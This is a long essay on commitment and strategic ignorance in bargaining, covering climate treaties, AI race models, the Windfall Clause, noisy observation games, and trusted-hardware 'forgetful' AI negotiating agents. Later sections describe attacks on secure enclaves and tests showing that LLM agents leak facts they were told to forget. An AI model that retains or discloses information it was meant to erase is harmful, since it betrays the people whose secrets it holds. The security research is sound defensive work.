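Each side also has to believe that the other is ignorant. Suppose A may have secretly found out who will win. She refuses an equal split if she knows she will win and accepts it if she knows she will lose, so if she accepts, B should conclude that he is more likely to win than she is. If q is the chance that she has found out, B's chance of winning once she accepts is 1/(2 − q). He does better by refusing the split if that chance is above 71%, so he should accept only if q is below 59%.

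Optimism can prevent agreement even when nobody has secret information. If A and B each think they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64, but the prize is only 100. They will reject an equal split whenever both rate their own chances above 71%.

People who disagree in this way may even pay to find out who is right. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of making $90 from his own horse would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each equally sure about his own horse, would pay for it together.

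### Uncertainty that delays agreement

Not knowing who will gain can also stop a reform that would benefit most people. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, cite a result of this kind by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, and 49 know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other 51, 20 will gain 1 and 31 will lose 1, but nobody knows who will lose. Each of the 51 expects to lose about 0.2 on average, so they vote the reform down, although 69 people would have gained.

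In this vote, only the 49 know their position. They could win by promising the others slightly more than 11 in total, if the others trusted them to pay.

Doubt about whether a measure will work is a separate obstacle. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reports a study by Richard Cooper of treaties against the spread of disease. Cooper found that governments cooperated only after they had largely resolved their uncertainty about what worked. In 2001, President George W. Bush gave incomplete scientific knowledge as one reason for opposing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. European officials concluded from the same uncertainty that waiting was dangerous.

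### Climate treaties

Kolstad modelled countries that can pollute or stop. Polluting saves a country 1 but costs every country, itself included, γ. The members of a treaty stop polluting only if their number multiplied by γ is more than 1. The smallest treaty that meets this condition is stable, because if one member left, the others would start polluting again. In a larger treaty, any one member could leave and the others still wouldn't pollute.

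Suppose there are ten countries and γ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.4. If none of them stopped polluting, their payoffs would total −17.5 on average.

| When countries learn γ | Members | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 7 if damage is low, 3 if it is high | −11.25 |
| After joining but before acting | 3 | −13 |
| Never | 4 | −10.5 |

Countries that know γ in advance form larger treaties on average, but they do worse than countries that never learn it, because the large treaty forms when damage is low and a treaty matters least. Finus and Pintassilgo note that Kolstad and Ulph later ranked the three cases in the same order.

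Here the countries are unsure how much damage pollution does to all of them, but each knows how it compares with the others. Finus and Pintassilgo separated this uncertainty from uncertainty about relative position, and let each country choose how much to cut. With four countries, a unit of cuts by any of them is worth 1 to the first, 2 to the second, 3 to the third and 4 to the fourth, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while outsiders consider only themselves. The table shows what happens when countries know which value is theirs and when they don't.

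| | Members | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never know their values | Any three | 162.5 |
| Know before joining, no payments between members | The two with the most at stake | 118.5 |
| Know before joining, payments allowed | Any three | 160 on average |
| For comparison, all four cooperate | Four | 200 |

Knowledge does harm here because countries with little to gain stay out of the treaty. Payments from the members with the most at stake bring those countries back and recover nearly all of the loss. When there are ten or more countries, knowledge plus payments is better than ignorance, since a treaty among countries with different stakes creates larger gains to share.

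When the countries were uncertain only about the size of the total benefit, learning improved the result. When they were uncertain about both its size and its division, learning first was best in groups of five or more if the countries could pay each other, and worst in groups of fewer than 29 if they could not. Finus and Pintassilgo call the conditions under which the veil helps "rather the exception than the rule" in *The role of uncertainty and learning* (2013). Dellink and Finus used a richer climate model with payments between regions in *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012), and also reached much more positive conclusions about learning.

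Even where ignorance helps, it leaves most of the problem unsolved. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, when countries don't know how much they value emission cuts, only three join a treaty, whether there are four countries or a hundred. Countries don't quarrel over shares, but each would still rather let the others cut emissions. The model also optimistically assumes that payments between countries cost nothing to arrange and are certain to be made.

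### Winners who break the agreement

An agreement made in ignorance requires the winner to give up part of the prize after learning the outcome. If A wins, she would rather keep 100 than hand over half. Suppose A would keep her word, but B would break his with probability r if he won. A's expected utility from signing is then 7.07(1 − r/2). If r is above 59%, this is less than the 5 she expects without an agreement.

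In a long relationship, the parties may keep their promises because they value future cooperation. Suppose future cooperation is worth 45 to a firm, and cheating would gain it either 20 or 60 in a given year, with equal probability. If the firm has to act before it knows which, cheating gains it 40 on average, so it cooperates. If it finds out first, it cheats when the gain is 60. *Relational Communication* (2019) describes a similar effect, in which public information weakens incentives because people must be willing to cooperate in each situation separately instead of only on average.

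Governments can limit their risk by signing for a fixed period. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect their benefits to change, and that an expiry date insures them against this. In a random sample of international agreements, expiry dates were more common where uncertainty was greater. But an agreement that expires before the winner is known gives only temporary insurance. If A's chance of winning has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 by the time of renewal, A will demand at least 64.

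### Racing to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) applies these ideas to a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. In this model, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's.

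Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Complete safety lowers a team's performance by 1 unit, the better performer always wins, and each team thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these risks.

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither knows any team's capability | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 33% |
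| Each knows both | 42% |

If both know that the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader can choose at most 0.3 units of safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A lead of 1 or more would make the race safe. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether reducing safety would win them the race, and in this example they don't find it worth the risk.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race, so that the weaker performer sometimes wins. They confirmed that it is at least as safe for teams to know nothing as for each to know its own capability. But publishing everyone's capabilities is only more dangerous than keeping them private if small leads usually decide the race. In their main illustration, publishing is safer when a lead of 0.1 gives less than a 65% chance of winning, mainly because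 teams that discover a wide gap compete less.

The case for secrecy is therefore weak. In the safest row of the table, teams do not know their own capabilities, which Emery-Xu and colleagues consider unrealistic. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge. The better option depends on how much luck is involved, which is hard to measure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his arsenal without proving its size, and the United States built missiles to overcome a Soviet lead that didn't exist. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The examples illustrate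 the model but barely test it, because each has other plausible explanations and the researchers chose them to match the model's predictions.

### The Windfall Clause

AI firms could also agree in advance on what the winner will do with its gains. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Windfall Clause* that firms bind themselves to donate a substantial part of any extremely large profits from AI. They suggest a rough threshold of annual profits of at least 1% of the world's total output, or more than a trillion dollars today. A firm that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing. They argue that this low expected cost also makes the promise permissible under American corporate law.

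In his talk *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe proposes that firms make a binding commitment before any of them comes close to such profits. Unlike A and B, they would promise the money to good causes instead of to the loser. A firm is insured only to the extent that it would rather see those causes get the money than its rival keep it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race. The pledge shrinks the difference between winning and losing, so firms have less reason to cut corners. In the two-team example, if the winner must donate everything, neither team gains by beating the other, so both choose complete safety. If a team values a donated prize at a fraction v of one it keeps, it gets v for certain. Without the clause, it wins half of the time and avoids disaster 58% of the time, for an average of 0.29.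 Both teams should sign if v is above 0.29.

Bova and colleagues found that firms gain more from the clause when the race is more dangerous, and that they would often still want a clause after learning each other's capabilities, though the terms may change. Suppose v is 0.5 and the leader turns out to be 0.6 ahead. It would get 0.6 without a clause and 0.5 under the full pledge, but it could get 0.71 by pledging 57% of the prize, just enough to make the race completely safe. A leader that is at least 1 ahead gains nothing from any pledge, because it can already be completely safe and still win.

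Once it is known who is ahead, the leader and the laggard may still have other ways to agree. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Getting every firm to sign is hard because a firm that stays out still benefits from its rivals' caution. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once all competitors have joined. This gives every firm a veto, including one that is too sure of winning. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that rivals can interpret the same uncertainty differently, so that one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other. Firms may therefore not share the belief in even odds that makes an early agreement attractive.

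Bova and colleagues' results on changing capabilities concern a firm that is still racing. Once it has won, it can keep the money, and they acknowledge that it may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Doubts about whether the winner would pay would make the race more dangerous long before anyone won. In the two-team example with v at 0.5 and a full pledge, a 20% chance that the winner would keep everything again gives both teams a reason to win, and raises the average chance of disaster from zero to 16%.

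## Making the sacrifice visible and hard to undo

A promise to give away a windfall, like any other sacrifice, changes what rivals do only if they believe it. Suppose the army in the earlier example burns its bridge on a foggy night, and the enemy advances in the morning, expecting it to retreat. The army now has to fight, which leaves it 2 worse off than retreating would have, and the fire has had no effect on the enemy.

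The outcome is less clear when the other side sees something but can't be sure of it. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that, by one common standard of prediction, even a report that is right 99% of the time can be worth nothing.

### Bagwell's example

A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. C stands for Cournot, as in the duopoly described earlier, and S for Stackelberg, an economist who studied the version in which one firm chooses first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out Bagwell's payoffs, listing the leader's payoff first.

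| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best to match the leader's choice. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if the follower can't see the leader's choice, both choose C and get 4 each. If the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader can choose S, the follower will match it, and the leader gets 5. Commitment therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

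Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If neither player randomises, there are two cases to check:

1. Both expect the leader to choose S. The follower then replies S even if the report says C, because it puts such a report down to error. But this means that the leader can switch to C without any reaction and get 6 instead of 5, so the expectation can't last.
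2. Both expect the leader to choose C. The follower replies C whatever the report says. The leader would get 3 by switching to S, so it stays with C and gets 4.

Only the second case is an equilibrium. The argument works for any error rate above zero. With no errors, a report of C would prove that the leader had chosen C, so the follower would reply C and the leader would lose by switching. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that "even a slight amount of noise" eliminates the first-mover advantage.

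### Leaders who are not fully predictable

The follower ignores the report because the follower is already certain what the leader has done. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that the game also has an equilibrium with randomised choices, in which the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

Let ε be the error rate, and suppose the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or false, since each case has probability ε(1 − ε), so the follower is indifferent after such a report and can reply S some of the time. After a report of S, the follower always replies S. The leader is willing to randomise only if S and C give it the same expected payoff, which requires the follower to reply S to a report of C with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

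| Error rate | Leader chooses S | Follower replies S to a report of C | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Turocy's calculations confirm that this equilibrium exists only if the report is right at least 75% of the time. (They also find a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely chooses S.)

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that predicts the one in the table. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, simulated players who learn or evolve in many ways. Almost all of these processes could end with both players choosing C, and that was often the only outcome.

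The leader doesn't have to randomise if the follower has other reasons for doubt. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that real followers are never completely sure of a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and so have a reason to use what they see. With Bagwell's payoffs and a 1% error rate, the follower goes by the report if its initial estimate of the chance of S is between 1% and 99%. If it thinks that 2% of leaders always choose S out of habit and 2% always choose C, it always goes by the report, and any other leader does best to choose S, for an average payoff of 4.98. With a 10% error rate, this much doubt would not be enough.

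People are most likely to miss a commitment when they are sure the other side will never make it. An enemy commander who is convinced that no army would burn its own bridge may assume the smoke comes from a cooking fire.

### Testing the prediction with students

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction with 142 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a similar game with payoffs in Deutschmarks. Leaders could expect 4.80 if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. After choosing, each leader drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the follower got a true or false report of the leader's choice. Players met a new partner each round.

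| Error rate | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fits the first round at a 10% error rate, when most leaders chose C. It fails once people have some experience. Followers mostly took the report as fact, and replied C to a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned this and chose S more often. There was no such trend in the game without errors. Huck and Müller attribute this partly to boredom, because some leaders seemed to switch to C for a change.

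The experiment is good evidence that a small chance of error doesn't destroy a commitment between people who play repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about a commitment made only once, to a stranger, through an obviously unreliable channel. The leaders also had just two choices, and Huck and Müller suggest that with more choices the result might fall between the predictions of the two theories.

### When looking costs money

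A follower may have to pay to find out what the leader has done, for example by hiring a surveyor or a lawyer. The economist Felix Várdy analysed this case in 2004. If the follower is sure that the leader has chosen S, it won't pay to check, so the leader can switch to C unseen. Without randomisation, the advantage therefore disappears again, however little it costs to look.

Randomising fully restores the leader's advantage if the cost of looking is small. Suppose looking costs the follower k in Bagwell's game. The leader chooses S with probability 1 − k, which makes the follower indifferent between looking and replying S without looking. The follower looks half the time, so the leader gets 5 from choosing S and an average of 5 from choosing C, which yields 4 or 6 with equal probability. This works as long as k is no more than ½. John Morgan and Várdy tested costly looking in an experiment,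 also published in 2004. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when looking cost little and lost it when looking cost a lot.

Randomising is not always possible. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies rivals who can spend any amount on winning a prize, such as lobbyists seeking a favourable law. The first lobbyist has a single best amount to spend and will always spend it. The second can work out that amount, so has no reason to spend anything on observing it, and the first gains nothing by moving early.

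The result reverses if the second player sees the outcome of the first player's effort rather than the effort itself. A long jumper can predict how hard her rival will try but not how far he will jump, so it is worth paying a little to learn the distance. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment in many standard economic models, but that this value returns if players are not perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that commitment can also keep its value in a contest if the second player can choose how precisely to look.

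Someone making a commitment can often avoid the problem by taking on the effort and expense of inspection. The house buyer, for instance, can send the seller a certified copy of his bet instead of inviting her to look for it in a public register.

Reports that sometimes fail to arrive do less harm than reports that may be false. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice with probability p and otherwise knows that it has seen nothing. If both expect S, a leader who switches to C gets 4 when seen and 6 when not, or 6 − 2p on average. That is less than the 5 it would get from S if p is above ½, so the leader chooses S and keeps its full advantage. In a similar game with different payoffs, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer found that the leader was sure to commit only if p was at least ¾.

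### Secret instructions to an agent

A principal can commit itself by hiring an agent whose contract rewards stubbornness. *Observable Contracts* (1991) shows that when everyone knows the contract's terms, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the game's only reasonable equilibrium.

Most contracts are private, however. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game hires a manager and can pay him for choosing either S or C. If the follower can't read the contract, the leader does better to reward C, which raises the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and replies C, so hiring the manager achieves nothing. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that secret contracts leave the possible equilibrium outcomes unchanged if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that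 some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent and sharing risk with him.

Katz added that these conditions usually fail. When they do, terms a firm includes for ordinary reasons can bind its agent as a side effect. For example, if firms in an industry have to pay commission to get any effort, a rival that hasn't seen a salesman's contract can still predict that he will push for more sales.

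Hiring an agent can also be informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a proposer who can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains for herself will accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it. But she could hire an agent and pay him only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one.

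A proposer who sees the agent but not his contract should make the high offer only if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the agent is under such orders. He has good reason to think so, because a responder who pays for an agent and then lets him accept $1 has wasted her money. Koçkesen and Ok therefore argue that hiring will work if it costs her less than the $4 she stands to gain. But the game has another equilibrium, in which the responder does not hire because the proposer would treat the hiring as a mistake and still offer $1. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also finds that secret delegation can help, depending on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to learn the terms.

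### Proving that something is missing

Schelling observes that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A person in poor health can have a doctor confirm it, and a firm with high costs can show its audited books. A bargainer who really has given something up should therefore have an advantage over one who is bluffing.

A missing option is much easier to verify than missing knowledge. The other side can inspect a burnt bridge or try the handle of a safe. It can't check that someone is still ignorant, because she could look in secret, leave no trace, and act as if she hadn't looked. Neyman showed that she also has a standing reason to do this.

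Good behaviour is only weak evidence of ignorance. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that her supplier reads her confidential files, and that a supplier who did would use them against her in half of their deals. After five fair deals, her estimate should fall below 1%. But a supplier who was saving the information for one very large deal would also treat her fairly in the small ones.

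**Physical destruction** is the most convincing way to remove an option, because there is nobody to bribe and the remains are visible. It works less well for knowledge. Burning an unread report shows that nobody will read that copy later, but not that nobody has read it already. (Proving that a computer has deleted something requires special hardware.)

A negotiator can give up an option or remain ignorant by leaving a key or a sealed report with a third party. A notary can hold it until the talks are over and testify that nobody asked for it. This testimony is useful only if the other side trusts the notary, so the other side should help choose him. Splitting a report's password among three custodians is safer still, because anyone who wanted to read the report early would have to corrupt all three.

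A published rule ties one decision to many others. Schelling mentions the common defence "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." A shop that quietly gives one customer $50 off loses $50. If the discount would become public and the shop would have to give it to 200 others, it would cost $10,050, so the shop's refusal is believable. This works for conduct that outsiders can see. A published promise not to read something is weak evidence that the promise will be kept, because breaking it in private sets no precedent.

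Sealed procedures are the best way to prove ignorance, because looking leaves visible evidence. Huck and Müller used one to keep followers from learning what leaders had chosen. Each leader wrote the choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. The experimenters wrote a report of the choice, which could be true or false, on the outside and sealed the envelope. The follower had to write a reply on the envelope before opening it. The order of events can also prove ignorance, as when the small firm in the procurement example bids before the report comes out.

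People who sincerely believe what they say need no device to back it up. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a buyer who has truly resolved to pay no more than $16,000 doesn't have to pretend, and may never find out what he would have done if the seller had refused.

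In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that if animals benefit from deceiving one another, they also benefit from detecting deception. Natural selection may then favour some self-deception, because an animal unaware of its own motives won't give them away. On this account, a negotiator who overrates her alternatives may be more convincing than one who knows the truth and hides it.

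Self-deception is a risky tool even if Trivers is right about its origin. People can't easily adopt a false belief on purpose, and the belief affects their other decisions. If a buyer convinces himself that a house worth $20,000 to him is worth only $16,000, he will turn it down at $17,000 and not realise that he has lost $3,000. A buyer who had made a bet would at least know what the bet was costing him. Strong feeling is also easy to fake, so a seller who meets many determined buyers will learn to ignore signs of it, such as bloodshot eyes.

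### How a sacrifice comes undone

Even a sacrifice that everyone has seen may not last. The parties may renegotiate it, as when the seller in the house-sale example pays for the buyer's release from his bet. *Commitments with Third Parties* (Green 1992) concludes that hiring an agent under a binding contract helps only if the principal can stop communicating with the agent or cut the agent off from the opponent. Otherwise the opponent can turn the contract against the principal by offering the agent a second one.

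In Koçkesen and Ok's example, the responder promises her agent 50 cents if he rejects a low offer. The proposer can make the low offer anyway and pay the agent 60 cents to accept it. The proposer then keeps $4.40 instead of $1, and the agent gets 10 cents more than he would for rejecting the offer. The responder gets $1 minus the cost of hiring the agent, which is less than she would have got by bargaining for herself.

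If everyone whose consent is needed to cancel the commitment can still talk before the deadline, and together they would gain by cancelling it, the other side should ask for a release before giving in. Chlass and Miettinen note that, in theory, commitments a party can revoke at a known cost affect only how the gains are divided and do not prevent agreement. Such a commitment can still win a concession, but the cost of revoking it limits how large that concession can be.

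A hidden spare key is harder to detect because its holder has good reason to keep quiet about it. He may reveal it by failing to make the preparations he would need without it. An army with no way back should be storing food and digging in. If it isn't, it may have boats downstream. Staff who can't open a shop's safe early should have planned what to do while a robber waits. Reluctance to allow an inspection is another sign, although a party may have honest reasons to keep strangers away from its defences or its safe. A surprise test is better evidence than an arranged visit because it leaves no time to hide the key.

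Someone who has arranged not to know a fact can also learn it through a side channel, such as a talkative colleague or a second set of records. The sign is that their decisions vary with that fact. Suppose a seller says he can't see which customers have invested in new machinery, but he charges the high price to 16 of the 20 who have invested and to 8 of the 20 who haven't. If he were setting prices without regard to investment, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

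A gap like this doesn't prove he has been looking, because larger customers may both invest more and pay more, and he can see their size. The customers should therefore compare firms of similar size, which they can do only if they are willing to show each other their prices. A careful cheat could also hide the pattern by using what he knows only some of the time, but he would then gain less from it.

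## Proving that an artificial agent has forgotten

People can't delete a memory on demand, let alone prove that they have, but software sometimes can. The owner of a program can let it read a secret, act on it and then erase everything it learned, and special hardware can help convince outsiders that nothing survived.

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what she knew or did earlier in the game. With imperfect recall, a player may lose the ability to tell apart two situations that she could once distinguish. If she can't tell whether she has been in the same situation before, she is absentminded.

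Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that a player can take once to forget selected facts. Taking it merges situations that she could otherwise tell apart. It doesn't change the payoffs, and she can't recover the memory later, but she remembers taking the pill and the other players see her take it. In the red-and-black card game, player A could look at the card, take the pill and then call a colour. B would contradict the call, and A's expected payoff would be 25 instead of 1.

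### Selling information that the buyer has to see

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in selling information. A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Suppose an inventor offers a manufacturer a new process. Only 30% of such processes work. A working process is worth 100 to the manufacturer and 40 to the inventor, who would have to develop it alone. The table shows what each gets if the process works.

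| | Inventor | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection and no sale | 40 | 0 |
| Manufacturer inspects and remembers | 0 | 100 |
| Manufacturer forgets unless he buys | 70 | 30 |

Without an inspection, the manufacturer will pay at most the average value of 30, which is too little for an inventor whose process works. If he inspects the process and remembers it, he can use it without paying, so the inventor won't show it to him. But if he is bound to forget it unless he buys, refusing leaves him with nothing, so he can't gain by pretending that the process is worthless. Both are better off at any price between 40 and 100, and a price of 70 splits the gain equally.

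Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with an American spy who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the spy while it checks the list. If it rejects the list, it gets its money back only after taking the amnesia pill. If it keeps the list, it can make the spy take the pill so that he can't sell the names again.

Secrecy is also inefficient for society. Arrow notes that once information exists, sharing it freely is the most efficient way to use it, since copying costs almost nothing. A forgetful buyer helps inventors get paid, but people who don't pay still can't use the invention.

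### Forgetting customers and past offers

A seller may also gain by forgetting his customers. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, scaled here to dollars, a customer visits a pharmacy on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100.

If the pharmacist remembers the customer, he charges $30 on the first day. On the second, he charges $60 if the customer bought and $30 if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if he would pay at least $60. The pharmacist earns an average of 0.4 × (30 + 60) + 0.3 × 30 = $45 over the two days. If he forgets the customer overnight, he charges $50 each day and earns an average of $50 over the two days.

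This gain comes at the expense of the customer, whose average benefit falls from $32.50 to $25. The gain also depends on the customer believing that the pharmacist will forget.

Forgetting can also strengthen a bargainer. A carpet seller asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each pretends to be someone who never gives way. They waste time waiting for each other to concede. Suppose the buyer publicly takes a pill that keeps him from knowing how long he has waited. He can then never conclude that he has waited long enough. Schlegel and Sun assume that only the buyer can forget, and construct an equilibrium in which the seller gives in. If the seller really never gives way, the buyer misses out on a carpet that he values at $12,000 and could have bought for $10,000.

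### How the machinery works

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the inventor's sale that uses existing hardware. Each party sends an AI agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation. This is meant to protect the data even if someone has taken over the computer's operating system.

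A sale could work as follows:

1. Both parties read the program that will host the negotiation. It releases the contract if the agents agree, and otherwise releases nothing.
2. The processor loads the program and computes a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker built in. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. The inventor checks the attestation and sends her invention in a form that only this program can decrypt. The manufacturer gives his agent a budget.
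4. The agents examine the invention and bargain over the price.
5. If both accept, the program gives the invention to the manufacturer and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes the session.

The attestation shows the inventor, before the manufacturer's agent learns anything, that the program has no instruction to keep a copy of her invention. The manufacturer has therefore committed himself in advance to forget, and she doesn't have to search his memory for traces of the invention. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, he can remember it, and she has to catch him misusing the information and sue.

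She could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift and asks only for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds might get an elephant.

The agents don't have to be perfect negotiators. The inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low, and the budget limits how much the manufacturer's agent can overpay. In one example, the inventor's share is 60% of the invention's value. Without a budget limit, the manufacturer stops gaining on average once its agent's errors can reach 40% of the value of the best possible invention, but a limit raises that threshold to 60%.

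### How the secret can escape

The inventor can still gain from the sale if deletion is imperfect. Suppose that after a refusal the manufacturer has a chance ℓ of getting the process anyway, which would leave the inventor with nothing. A refusal is then worth 100ℓ to him and 40(1 − ℓ) to her, so splitting the gain from a sale equally lowers the price to 70(1 − ℓ). This is more than the 40 she could earn alone if ℓ is below 3/7, or about 43%.

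Attackers can sometimes infer a secret from side channels, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. According to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk, an attack in 2024 used patterns in encrypted data to extract the parameters of AI models. The timeline also records that in 2022 some machines were still passing attestation months after their flaws became public.

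Attestation can also miss part of the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attack in which false configuration tables made a protected machine give fake devices access to its memory. The attestation didn't cover these tables, so an attacker could have read users' messages while it remained valid. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed the flaw by adding the tables to the attestation.

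Even without such flaws, the inventor has to trust the company that made the chip, since anyone with the company's signing keys could forge an attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind this hardware are acceptable.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a valuable secret among five providers, so that at least three would have to collude to read it. They assume a 4.4% chance of catching three colluders and a penalty of $7.5 billion for each. On these figures, which they call somewhat ad hoc, the arrangement could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. Halving the penalty would halve that limit. If the five providers used the same make of chip, they might also share a flaw.

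The hardware cannot show whether copies were made elsewhere. The pharmacist could run his sales through a forgetful program and still keep a camera above the till. To convince his customers, he would have to show that the program was his only source of information about them.

The agents' answer can leak information too. A manufacturer could tell his agent to end the talks after five minutes if the process uses platinum and after ten if it doesn't. Releasing every refusal at a fixed time would prevent this. But just learning that something is possible can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues note that during the Second World War, news that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid unproductive lines of research.

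### Whether agents trust the protection

A sale also requires the inventor's agent to reveal enough for the buyer to judge the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this disclosure with ten language models in 2,000 runs. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention, and another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

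| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.30 |
| It is protected, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| It is protected, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is protected, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. On average, they disclosed only a little more after a successful attestation than after an unsupported claim of security. Seven models disclosed more, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71% less. The environment and attestations were simulated, and newer models may behave differently. An inventor could avoid relying on her agent's judgement by checking the attestation herself and then telling the agent what to reveal.

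### Agents that keep what they should forget

Deletion is much harder when an agent has to forget one fact but continue its other work. A long-running agent copies what it reads into summaries, plans and a cache of intermediate calculations. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove a fact from such an agent. They used 280 simulated sessions from three sets of tasks, and asked the agent either one ordinary question or six designed to draw the fact out.

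They also ran a test in which the agent read that a user wanted to avoid a certain provider. The user then withdrew this preference, and the agent had to choose between that provider and a similar one. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time.

| Method | Leaked the fact, one question | Leaked the fact, six questions | Avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
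| No action | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the stored memory | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the source, keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay the session without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Restart and rerun without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |

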